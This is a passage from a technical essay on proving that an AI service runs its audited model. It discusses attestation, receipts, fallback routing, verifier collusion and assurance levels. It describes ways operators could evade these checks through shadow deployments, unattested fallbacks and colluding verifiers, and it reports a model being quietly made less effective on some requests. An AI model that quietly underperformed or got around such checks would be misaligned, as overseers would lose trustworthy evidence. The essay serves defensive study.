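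Declaring every version makes reporting more effective even if no more people know about the unaudited model. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar model on an internal server may take it for ordinary research. If the company publishes a list of approved versions and the rules for testing, the engineer can see that this one isn't on the list. Forethought also recommends secure channels for reports and protection from retaliation. Those channels should lead outside the company, since the executive may control the internal ones.

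### Acting only on answers with receipts

Another approach is to assume that the private model may exist and limit what its user can do with it. An institution could refuse to act on an AI system's output without a receipt that ties the output to an audited model. The institution then becomes the relying party and, unlike the privileged user, has a reason to want the check.

Suppose a finance ministry lets AI agents prepare payments. Its payment system would accept an agent's instruction only after checking the receipt's signature, finding the model's hash on the list of audited models, and confirming that the receipt covers this instruction. If an official has a private model prepare the payment, there is no valid receipt, so the system rejects the instruction. The ministry doesn't need to find or count undeclared chips to enforce this rule.

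In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a format that could carry some of this evidence between institutions. A TRACE record is signed and shows which software ran, which policies governed it, what kinds of data it handled and which tools it used. OPAQUE developed the format with hardware makers including AMD and Intel and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. This description comes from the vendor, and the format is new. No format can make an institution reject answers that arrive without a record.

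The rule works best when AI systems act directly, such as by making payments, changing software or controlling equipment, because every instruction then passes through a machine that can require a receipt. The rule also addresses part of the concern about AI loyal to one leader. If a ministry's systems accept commands only from audited models, the leader can't simply replace its officials with a private, unaudited model that obeys every order.

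The rule is much weaker when a person passes on the answer. An official can read a private model's draft and submit it under their own name, and the institution will see an ordinary human decision. Requiring receipts for all documents would stop people from writing anything themselves. A receipt is also poor evidence if the user supplied the text and the audited model repeated it, so the institution should examine the request as well as the answer.

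The leader of an institution may also be able to suspend the rule. This is harder when several institutions enforce it. For example, a payment might need approval from both the ministry and the central bank, each with its own verification software and its own list of audited models. The privileged user would then have to persuade both to make an exception.

### Private advice

A receipt rule constrains actions that need other people's cooperation, but not advice that someone reads alone. An executive could ask a private model which rivals to approach, which legal loophole to use or how to win a board vote, and then act within their normal powers. Nobody else receives the model's answer, so nobody else can demand a receipt for it.

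Forethought thinks that such advice could help someone gain power if only one person had it, though it is unsure how far AI will surpass people in politics and strategy. Its main remedy is to make strategic AI public where possible, and otherwise to give board members, employees, auditors and legislators from several parties the same level of access as the company's executives and the head of state.

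Sharing access to the declared model reduces what the privileged user gains from a shadow deployment, though it doesn't reveal one. If the declared model gives the board equally good advice, a private version without safeguards offers a smaller advantage. This works only if the declared model is nearly as capable as the private one, because an operator can give everyone equal access to the declared model while keeping a much stronger one secret.

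## What answers when the attested service is full, down or declines a request?

Often a second model answers, and it may be neither audited nor attested. Operators keep it ready for busy hours, outages and requests that the first model's safety filter rejects. Serving an unaudited model this way requires no privileged user or secret deployment. The attested machines run the audited model M and pass every check, while some of the service's answers come from the second model.

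Engineers build fallback paths to keep a service running, so they tend to judge these paths by reliability. An auditor also has to find out which models each path can send requests to.

### Four ways out of the attested service

The most familiar reason for a different model to answer is overflow or an outage. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a study of model substitution by AI providers, that a provider under heavy load might reroute requests to a less busy variant of the model, such as one fine-tuned on different data. The provider may mean no harm, but a customer who isn't told can't tell which model their results apply to.

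Safety filters can also change which model answers. When a classifier, usually a smaller AI system, flags a question as dangerous, the operator passes it to a weaker model that can do less damage. If the audit covered only the stronger model, the riskiest questions go to a model that the auditor never tested.

Older client software can't check attestations. Refusing its requests would cut off paying customers, so an operator may keep an address running for them that doesn't require attestation, and requests sent there can go to any machine.

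Some regions and hardware lack suitable TEEs. NVIDIA added them to its GPUs with the Hopper and Blackwell generations, so a data centre with older chips can't attest its GPUs. A contract that keeps data in one country may still require the operator to use that data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to connect an AI chip without its own TEE to a TEE on the main processor. The evidence then depends on the processor's code, because the AI chip can't attest to itself.

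### What current services do

Anthropic and OpenAI both document automatic switches between models. The main sources for Anthropic are *Refusals and fallback*, which covers Claude Fable 5 for developers, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers Anthropic's apps. The main sources for ChatGPT are OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *Troubleshooting model feature access*.

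| Trigger | What happens | What the provider promises to tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| A filter flags a developer's request to Fable 5 | Refusal, or an answer from a fallback model the developer has listed | The response names the answering model |
| Fable 5 is overloaded or fails | The developer gets an error | The error itself |
| A filter flags a request to Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's apps | Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 answers, or Anthropic blocks the request | A notice, and a label naming the answering model |
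| A ChatGPT user reaches a Thinking limit | ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" | When the limit resets, if known |
| A user on the $200 plan reaches the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit | GPT-5.6 Thinking takes over | When the limit resets, if known |
| A ChatGPT model is at capacity | The user has to wait or choose another model | A message about capacity |
| OpenAI detects suspicious account activity | A temporary downgrade is possible | Possibly a notification |

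Anthropic's developer interface offers no attestation, but during an outage it returns an error rather than switching to another model. If a model refuses a request and the fallback model is overloaded, the interface returns the original refusal.

Developers can misread which model answered, even when the response includes a model's name. If a filter interrupts Fable 5 while it is streaming an answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. The opening message then names only Fable 5, although both models wrote part of the answer. A marker at the point of handover and a usage record at the end identify the second model.

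If the developer isn't streaming, Anthropic also sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a handover. Those responses have no handover marker, but they still include the model's name.

In Anthropic's apps, the filters scan files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so a document the user hasn't read closely can switch the conversation to the weaker model. Switching is on by default, and the conversation stays there until the user changes it back. If the user turns switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

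### How common the exception is

Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. The rate varies widely between fields, and Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 for cybersecurity to expect frequent fallbacks.

Benchmark scores can also reflect a combination of models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scored Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of the Fable 5 tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work.

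An auditor who tests a service this way is testing both models together with the filter that chooses between them. The auditor learns little about either model alone, and a stricter filter would change the result.

### When the notice is missing

Switching to another model, even an unaudited one, isn't covert substitution if the user knows about it. It therefore matters whether providers tell users about the switch, and they haven't always done so.

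Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 originally described making the model less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported on his blog that Anthropic apologised after an outcry in June 2026 and switched to a visible fallback. Earlier that year, OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, developers' logs and a test version of the command-line tool showed which model had answered, but other apps got the notice only later.

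In August 2026, ChatGPT users reported a worse problem, which was being switched to a different model without being told. In the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user posted details of a GPT-5.6 request that ChatGPT had assigned to GPT-5.5 mini, and said no notice had appeared. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded and routed to the 5.5*, another user said the answers were still labeled GPT-5.6. A closing reply on behalf of OpenAI's team said the team had worked on the problem, that account activity can temporarily limit access to some models, and that the team couldn't give details of the checks.

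These are user reports without independent confirmation. Restricting a suspicious account may be reasonable, but if the model label was wrong, this was substitution regardless of motive.

Even a reliable notice is only the operator's claim. It also may not reach everyone who uses the model, because a company that builds an app on Anthropic's interface decides whether to show its customers the model's name.

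Fallback models can also be hard to test. When OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users in March 2026, it left the model out of the selection menu, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An auditor using a paid account could easily have missed it.

### How an operator could make the exception routine

From outside, a dishonest fallback path can look just like an honest one. Suppose that the attested machines can answer A requests a second and that D requests arrive. When D is greater than A, the share that overflows is

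1 − A/D.

If 100 requests arrive each second and the attested machines can handle 90, 10% of requests overflow to the other model. If the machines can handle only 20, 80% overflow. The attestations are genuine in both cases, and the operator can truthfully say that it uses the other model only when the attested service is full.

The operator also sets the usage limits, the filter's sensitivity, how long a request may wait, which regions get TEEs and when support for old clients ends. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a legitimate filter change. After a report of a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the behaviour and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. An operator with bad motives could make the same kind of change to move traffic away from an audited model.

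Attestation doesn't protect against outages the operator causes. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explicitly excludes such cases, because whoever runs the infrastructure can refuse to start a protected program or shut it down.

A verifier should ask how often requests take each fallback path and treat a high rate as a failure of the attestation guarantee. The operator's own count is weak evidence. A router inside a TEE can count its routing decisions and sign the totals, but it can't count requests that never reach it.

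### What attested capacity costs

Running a model inside a TEE slows it down, mainly because the processor and GPU have to encrypt the data they exchange. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on one NVIDIA H100. In 2026, NVIDIA published its own measurements of its newer HGX B300 system, using a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

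| Test | Loss of throughput | Extra machines needed for every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one request | 15.4% | 182 |
| Cai and colleagues, 64 simultaneous requests | 2.9% | 30 |
| NVIDIA, smallest loss | 1.0% | 10 |
| NVIDIA, largest loss | 7.5% | 81 |

The last column follows from the loss d, since 1/(1 − d) protected machines do the work of one ordinary machine. Users would hardly notice the added delay. In the H100 test, the wait for the first word rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request and from 68 to 79 milliseconds with 64 requests.

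The overhead on the H100 shrank as requests increased, which fits NVIDIA's explanation that the fixed overhead of sending each piece of work securely affects small pieces most. But in NVIDIA's own test with shorter prompts, the loss grew from 2.0% at 4 requests to 7.5% at 128. The two sets of results don't support a simple rule about load, and their hardware, models and software all differed, so an operator has to measure its own workload.

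The 3% to 8% slowdown alone is a modest reason to keep unattested machines. Spare capacity probably costs more. A service that needs 600 machines for most of the day and 1,000 for two hours would have 400 idle for the other 22 hours if it used only attested machines. Older GPUs without TEEs are a tempting substitute because the operator has already paid for them.

### Audit every destination

The simplest remedy is to fail closed, which means returning an error to the user when the attested service can't answer. The operator can return fewer errors by adding fallback models, provided that the auditor approves each one and the machines attest it. A compressed version of M for busy hours counts as a separate model.

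The auditor also has to test the handover between models. If one model can finish another's answer, the test should include half-written answers, since a model may behave differently when it continues text that another model began.

The list of fallback models also needs a version number. The instructions for testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) list Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5 by August 2026. An audit of only Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would no longer have covered the whole service.

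If an operator has no readable copy of the weights, key release stops it from starting M on unattested hardware in an emergency, but not from running another model there. Key release can also make an outage worse. Machines that are already running usually don't need the key again, but new ones do, so the operator can't add capacity if the key broker fails. A second broker with the same rules solves this, whereas an emergency procedure that skips the check would create another fallback path.

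Older clients can use separate software to check the attestation evidence. Cohere, an AI company, offers a proxy that does this before any data leaves the customer. Web browsers have a similar limitation, since a page can't require a particular key for its connection. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a commercial service that runs models in TEEs, where the client encrypts the message itself to an attested key. If neither method works, or a region has no TEEs, the operator can keep the old address but shouldn't claim that it serves the audited model.

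### A router with a measured list

If an ordinary load balancer directs requests, the operator can add a destination at any time. A router inside a TEE can instead carry a list of permitted destinations that its own measurement covers.

In Tinfoil's system, the list ties each model's name to a public repository that contains the approved configuration. The list is part of the router's program, so changing it changes the router's measurement. The operator's other systems can only suggest machines to the router. For each one, the router checks the hardware's signature, compares the machine's measurement with the expected one from the repository's latest signed release, and forwards requests only over a connection that uses the attested key. It repeats the check periodically and drops a machine whose attestation has expired.

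However, the list specifies a repository, not specific weights. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the router would accept it without any change to its own measurement. A public log would record the release, but a client that checked only the router wouldn't detect the change. An auditor should therefore require the list to contain the hashes of the audited models. Alternatively, clients can compare the measurements the router publishes for each model with the auditor's values.

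The client also needs a fallback rule for the router. One of Tinfoil's libraries tries to verify each available router and uses a default address if all of them fail. This is safe only if the client verifies the default address too. Tinfoil says its client software checks the TEE before sending any data.

### One request during an outage

Suppose an auditor has approved M and a smaller model, B. The router's list contains the hashes of both models and a rule that allows B only if no machine with M is available and the client has agreed to B. A power failure shuts down the machines that run M, and then a clinic's software sends a question.

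1. The clinic's software checks the router's attestation and its tie to the connection. Both are in order, so it sends the question and states that it accepts M or B.
2. The router decrypts the question inside its TEE and looks for a machine that runs M. None responds.
3. The operator's management system suggests two replacements. One has no TEE, so it can't produce an attestation. The other has a genuine TEE but runs a newer version of M that the auditor hasn't seen. The router rejects both.
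4. The router applies its fallback rule and finds a machine in another data centre that runs B. The attestation is fresh and the measurement is on the list, so the router forwards the question over a connection tied to that machine.
5. B answers. The router returns the answer with a receipt, which records that the client asked for M, that no machine with M was available, and that B answered, with B's hash.
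6. The clinic's software checks the receipt and shows B's name beside the answer.

If the clinic had accepted only M, the router would have returned an error at step 4.

The operator controlled the power supply and the suggested replacements throughout. If the router's code is correct and its TEE is uncompromised, the operator could delay or prevent an answer but couldn't provide one from an unapproved model. The receipt can't prove that the power failure was accidental, because the router can detect only that no machine responded.

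Tinfoil's router already performs checks like those in steps 3 and 4, and each of its responses identifies the machine that answered. The receipt in this example also identifies the model, and it must be signed because an intermediate server could alter an unsigned label.

### How much availability to give up

A service that receives ten questions a second and is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, during which about 26,000 questions arrive. If the operator fails closed, those questions go unanswered, while an unattested fallback would answer them all but leave the operator with no evidence of which model did so.

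A second audited and attested model removes most of this conflict. If each model is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at once for about 2.6 seconds a month, which affects 26 questions. But failures are rarely independent. If both models depend on a power supply or attestation service that is down 0.05% of the time, at least 12,960 questions go unanswered. Giving each model its own may therefore improve availability more than adding a third model.

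Someone who wants a recipe may reasonably prefer an answer from an unaudited model to no answer, but a clinic that chose the service for its audit may not. The operator can offer an unattested service under a different name and let the user choose it when the attested one is down. When software runs unattended, no user is there to choose, so it should wait or stop unless its owner has approved the unattested service in advance.

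## What if whoever checks the attestation sides with the operator?

Then users can receive an "approved" result for a model that no auditor examined, even when the hardware, the measurement and the channel binding work correctly. In the clinic example, the router's list protected the clinic because an auditor had approved both hashes on it. If someone had added an unaudited model's hash, the router could have forwarded the question to that model, and the clinic's software would have accepted the receipt.

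Even without a bribe, a verifier that depends on the operator for future work has a reason to be lenient. A verifier that skips checks to save money can produce the same false result.

### Three ways to get a false "approved"

RFC 9334 separates the role that supplies reference values from the role that judges evidence against them. For collusion, a third power also matters, which is telling relying parties the result. Suppose the operator wants to serve an unaudited model, M′, in place of M. It could get help from whoever does any of these jobs:

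- Approving reference values: the keeper of the approved list adds the hash of M′. The machine reports that hash truthfully, and an honest verifier finds a match.
- Judging the evidence: the list contains only M, but the verifier overlooks the mismatch or applies a policy that never compares the weights' hash.
- Reporting the result: the verifier finds the mismatch but signs an "approved" result anyway, perhaps only for certain relying parties.

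Anyone who has the original evidence and the list can expose a false judgment or a false report by comparing the two again. A false approval is harder to expose because the evidence matches the list, so only someone who knows which weights the auditor examined can detect it.

*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design that lets banks prove fair-lending figures to their supervisors, has the same limitation. Its cryptography can show that a validator with a separate key signed off on a bank's model, but not that the validator reviewed the model properly. The paper leaves that question to supervisors and doesn't claim to solve validator collusion.

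Some designs divide the verifier's work. In *TrustMee* (2026), the hardware maker writes and signs the program that checks evidence from its own platform, and the verifier runs that program in a sandbox. Whoever runs the verifier still applies the approval policy and holds the key that signs the results, so they can sign a false result.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design that puts part of the verifier inside the attested service. The service checks its own GPU and starts the model only if the check succeeds, so users don't have to examine the GPU's evidence. The operator can't weaken this check unnoticed, because the checking program is part of the measured configuration. But users now depend on whoever approved that configuration, so control over the reference values matters even more.

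### Cohere's two paths

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to check its Model Vault Encrypted service. The customer runs a proxy in both, but who checks the attestation evidence depends on the type of processor.

On AMD processors, the proxy is the verifier. It sends the service a nonce, receives the raw evidence and compares it with an approved policy. For the GPU, it relies on NVIDIA's attestation service to compare the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, and it checks NVIDIA's signature on the reply.

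On Intel processors, the verifier is Intel Trust Authority, which Intel runs online. It examines the evidence and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the policy Intel applied, and the token's link to the service's encryption key.

| Question | AMD path | Intel path |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence? | The customer's proxy, with NVIDIA's help for the GPU | Intel |
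| Who reports the result? | The proxy acts on its own result | Intel, in a signed token |
| Who publishes the approved measurements? | Cohere | Cohere |
| Who could pass off a mismatch as a match? | Whoever controls the proxy's code, or NVIDIA for the GPU | Intel, or whoever controls the proxy's code |

A customer on the Intel path already has to trust Intel's chips, and must also trust the people who run the online service. Intel lets customers check the service by submitting a token and receiving proof that every component involved in issuing it ran unmodified code inside Intel's own TEEs. This protects against a rogue employee but not against Intel itself, because the proof comes from Intel hardware.

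Reference values are approved in much the same way on either path. Cohere writes the software that runs in the TEE and publishes the approved measurements in a public repository called Integritee. On the AMD path, the proxy installs a new policy only if the policy's signature ties it to the repository's release process and to a public log called Rekor. GitHub, which hosts the repository, could therefore withhold a policy but couldn't forge one.

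Cohere also says that the software inside the TEE is open source and reproducibly built, so customers can confirm that the approved measurements match code they can read. They would need the same assurance about the proxy, because Cohere supplies that too. None of this shows that an independent auditor examined the model. The documentation lists measurements of the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, but no separate measurement of the weights. A customer worried about substitution would have to find out which part of the evidence covers them.

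Cohere's app also displays a verification badge. A customer who looks only at the badge relies on Cohere to report the result of its own check.

### Who keeps the list for grant applications?

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) proposes a design in which an outsider verifies the attestation. In its scenario, a public agency scores funding applications with an AI model and keeps the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants and an appeal board still need evidence that the agency used the model it declared.

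The agency prepares a manifest containing the approved hashes of the model, rubric, prompt template and serving software. It signs the manifest when it adopts its evaluation policy and adds the manifest to a public log. Before scoring begins, an outside verifier, which could be an audit authority or the chip maker's own service, compares the machine's attestation with the manifest. Each application then produces a signed and timestamped bundle that includes the measurement and the scores. The bundle goes into a log that allows additions but no deletions. Anyone who has the bundle, the manifest and the chip maker's certificates can repeat the comparison.

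Suppose the agency opens a funding round in March, and an applicant appeals in June. The design handles three possible substitutions differently:

1. In April, the agency switches to M′ but leaves the manifest alone. The attestation no longer matches. If the verifier hides this, the appeal board can find out by repeating the comparison.
2. In June, the agency adds M′ to the manifest to cover up what it did in April. The log shows that the new manifest is later than the scores.
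3. In February, the agency puts M′ in the manifest before the round opens. Every check passes, even if no auditor has seen M′.

The paper recognises the third problem. It says that protection against the wrong model depends on a correctly maintained manifest, and that an agency that maintains its own manifest has a conflict of interest. It favours giving the manifest to a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations, but leaves the arrangements to future work. As long as the agency keeps the manifest, the independent verifier is checking the agency's machine against a list that the agency controls.

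A smaller change would be to let the agency keep control of the rubric and prompt but have the verifier reject any model hash that lacks the auditor's signature. The agency could then no longer approve M′ alone, though it could still try to persuade the auditor to sign it.

In the design's diagram, the auditor returns the verification result to the agency and deals with applicants only when they appeal, so an applicant who doesn't appeal hears the result only from the agency. Giving each applicant their own bundle would let them repeat the check or ask someone else to do it.

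### What a public log can expose

The usual structure for such a log is a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries a, b, c and d and a hash function H,

root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) ).

Changing or removing any entry changes the root. To prove that c is in the log, the log's keeper needs to supply only H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)), because anyone with c can then recompute the root. For a log of a million entries, this proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a longer log contains everything in an earlier version, in the same order.

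The log's keeper signs each root. Suppose the keeper shows an auditor a list containing only M but gives one user's software a list that also contains M′. At first, the user's list could look like a later version of the auditor's, although the auditor would discover M′ by comparing the two. Once the keeper adds any entry other than M′ to the auditor's list, neither list extends the other, and no valid proof can reconcile their roots. If the auditor and the user then compare the signed roots they received, the keeper's signatures prove that it gave them conflicting versions.

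Users have to compare the log roots they receive, because each version of the log looks correct by itself. Independent witnesses can do this for everyone by collecting roots and signing only those that extend what they have already seen. Users' software then accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it, so the log's keeper needs help from witnesses to maintain two versions.

If the public list includes M′, everyone's log roots agree, so comparing them won't expose the error. Someone still has to check whether an auditor examined M′. The log also can't reveal a private approval that nobody entered. A log of reference values doesn't show conflicting verdicts either, so a verifier should also log its results, along with the evidence or a hash of it.

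### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

No log can show whether an auditor did honest work, so the auditor's incentives matter. Some of the best evidence about these incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

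- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Under the old rules, plants paid about 24,000, although a full audit cost roughly 40,000.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. Half of these repeat visits came within about ten days of the original.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

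Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The gap was wider for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors reported particulate violations at 7% of plants, but the true figure was 59%, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial. The auditors' low prices suggest that many hadn't taken all the required measurements.

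The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Before the trial, Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, and let the regulator disqualify firms for false reports. False reporting was still widespread. Rotating auditors is therefore a weak remedy if the next auditor also depends on the plant for its fee.

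The trial tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. With repeat checks alone, plants can still choose whom to hire, so auditors still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Higher pay alone doesn't stop a plant from adding a bribe.

In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that randomly assigns auditors across the state. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says neither auditors nor regulators can now choose who audits a particular plant.

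### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but J-PAL considers it reasonable to expect similar results from reforms adapted to other audit markets. Whether the findings apply to AI depends on whether the check covers the attestation or the model.

Repeating an attestation check is easier than repeating a pollution reading. Smoke changes from day to day, but the same evidence, reference values and policy should always give the same result. The check also takes little computation, since it mainly involves verifying signatures and comparing hashes. If an inspector repeated only 20% of checks, as in Gujarat, a verifier that issued three false approvals would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of escaping detection. A second verifier can instead repeat every check if the first one keeps the evidence.

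Repeating a model audit is much harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, estimates that even a basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, though this figure is very uncertain. It also estimates that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but random assignment gives less protection if the pool contains only a handful of auditors who all need good relations with the same few companies.

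Two honest auditors may also disagree about whether a model is safe, so a repeat audit that reaches a different conclusion is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a repeat pollution test that gives a different reading. A repeat audit can still establish simpler facts, such as whether the first auditor ran the tests it reported and whether the hash belongs to the model it tested.

Enforcement also mattered in Gujarat, where the regulator wanted accurate reports and could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Better incentives for auditors achieve much less if nobody acts on their findings.

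### When a government holds every role

A regulator may not want accurate reports about its own government. A government can operate a model, be its main customer and employ the people who evaluate it. If one of its agencies also keeps the reference values that attestations are checked against, the government can serve an unaudited model without help from anyone outside it.

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes this conflict of interest in the executive branch. The executive buys AI from the leading companies, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The executive also controls export licences for the chips these companies need, and its own agencies evaluate the models and classify the results.

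These agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for one that favours the executive itself. In another version of the article, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman add that a company may bias its model without being asked if it expects faster approval or a better contract in return.

That argument concerns hidden loyalties, which attestation can't detect. But the same conflict applies to approving reference values. Officials who want a private version of a model could have a friendly evaluator approve its hash, and the attestation would then confirm that the approved version is running.

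The think tank proposes an evaluator outside the executive, either in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. For attestation, the evaluator would need to sign the reference values as well as test the models. It would also need access to classified systems, because the executive could otherwise withhold a model by classifying the model's use. An evaluator that answers to Congress is less independent when the president's party controls Congress, so its budget and appointments need protection too.

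### Let the client check

The most direct way to avoid a dishonest verifier is to have the user's own software judge the evidence, so that nobody else needs to judge it or report the result. When the measured program is public, the user can also calculate its expected measurement, as Jin and colleagues suggest.

Users can't check the hash of secret weights this way, because they don't have the file to compute it from. They need the auditor's signed statement that the hash belongs to the audited model. Client checking therefore works well against a dishonest verifier, but it can't detect an auditor's false statement. It also doesn't stop users who are willing to use an unaudited model, so a regulator needs its own verifiers.

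### Require several verifiers to agree

Another remedy is to require approval from several verifiers. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10% chance of siding with the operator. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three collude is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If approval from any two is enough, the chance rises to 2.8%. Requiring all three is safer but less reliable. If each verifier is independently unavailable 1% of the time, the service can't get all three approvals about 3% of the time.

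The multiplication is wrong if the same operator pays all three. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator uses its payments to win over every verifier at once. Otherwise each colludes independently with probability q. To keep each verifier's total risk at 10%, q has to satisfy

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1,

which gives q ≈ 0.053. The chance that all three collude is then 0.05 + 0.95q³, or about 5%. That is 50 times the figure for independent verifiers, although each one is exactly as trustworthy as before.

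| Number of verifiers who must agree | All collude, if independent | All collude, with a shared paymaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Adding verifiers can't reduce the risk below 5%, because the same paymaster can influence all of them. If that influence is the only reason any of them would collude, either all of them collude or none do, and the risk stays at 10%.

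If all three verifiers use one list of approved hashes, whoever controls that list can mislead them all. Even honest verifiers that run the same software share its flaws. For example, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a flaw in how part of an open-source verifier handles the freshness of evidence from security chips. Independent verifiers therefore need separate funding and separately written software, and each should get the approved hashes directly from the auditor.

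### Test the verifier with bad evidence

Spot checks can also include evidence that should fail. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes the conditions and sees whether the inspector reports the change. This would be impractical with a factory's emissions but is easy with attestation, because a regulator can run the wrong model on its own TEE, submit the evidence and see whether the verifier rejects it.

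This test catches a verifier that approves everything to save work. It probably won't catch one that makes an exception only for M′, because the regulator doesn't know which hash to try. Repeating the verifier's real decisions can reveal that exception, so a regulator should do both.

### How much assurance an audit can give

Even perfect verification leaves the question of how much to trust the audit behind the approved hash. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for expressing this:

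| Level | Duration | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Auditors largely take the company's statements at face value |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Auditors check that the deployed model is the audited one, but can miss shadow systems and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Auditors assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent |
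| AAL-4 | Continuous | Entirely new ways of cheating could still succeed |

These levels describe audits of whole companies, so they cover much more than attestation. They still help with collusion because they state which auditors must be honest. AAL-3 assumes that one auditor is honest, but that auditor can block a false approval only if all the auditors must agree. Under a majority rule, two dishonest auditors could outvote the honest one.

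From AAL-3 upward, the auditor's payment has to come from a source other than the audited company. AAL-4 adds independently selected teams with "no shared dependencies", which addresses the problem in the probability calculation. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators and industry-wide levies as possible payers. They don't recommend one, because the evidence is limited, and they cite the Gujarat trial as one of the few exceptions.

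In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They list hardware attestation among the methods for AAL-4, but an operator can adopt it much earlier. A service could therefore have strong evidence that it runs a particular model even if the only audit of that model took three weeks and relied on the company's own statements. Recording the assurance level beside each approved hash would let relying parties see how much assurance the audit provided.

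The proposal also calls for an independent body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who fail. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members of its board, to make it harder for one government to capture the body. They also want many of the board's members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

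## What if the attestation hardware is compromised?

A machine with compromised attestation hardware can present a valid attestation for the audited model M while running another model. Honest auditors and verifiers can't prevent this, because they rely on a signature that only uncompromised hardware is supposed to produce. The hardware can fail in two ways. Someone may copy the signing key out of the chip or get a genuine chip to sign a false measurement.

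### From a secret in the chip to a signature

Each processor contains a secret set when the chip is made. The chip derives an attestation key from this secret and signs its measurements with that key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the manufacturer can certify the key as genuine because it knows either the key or the secret behind it. A verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it already trusts, and checks the signature on the attestation.

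In AMD's SEV-SNP, the key also depends on the version of the chip's firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the method, which is a chain of hashes:

s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

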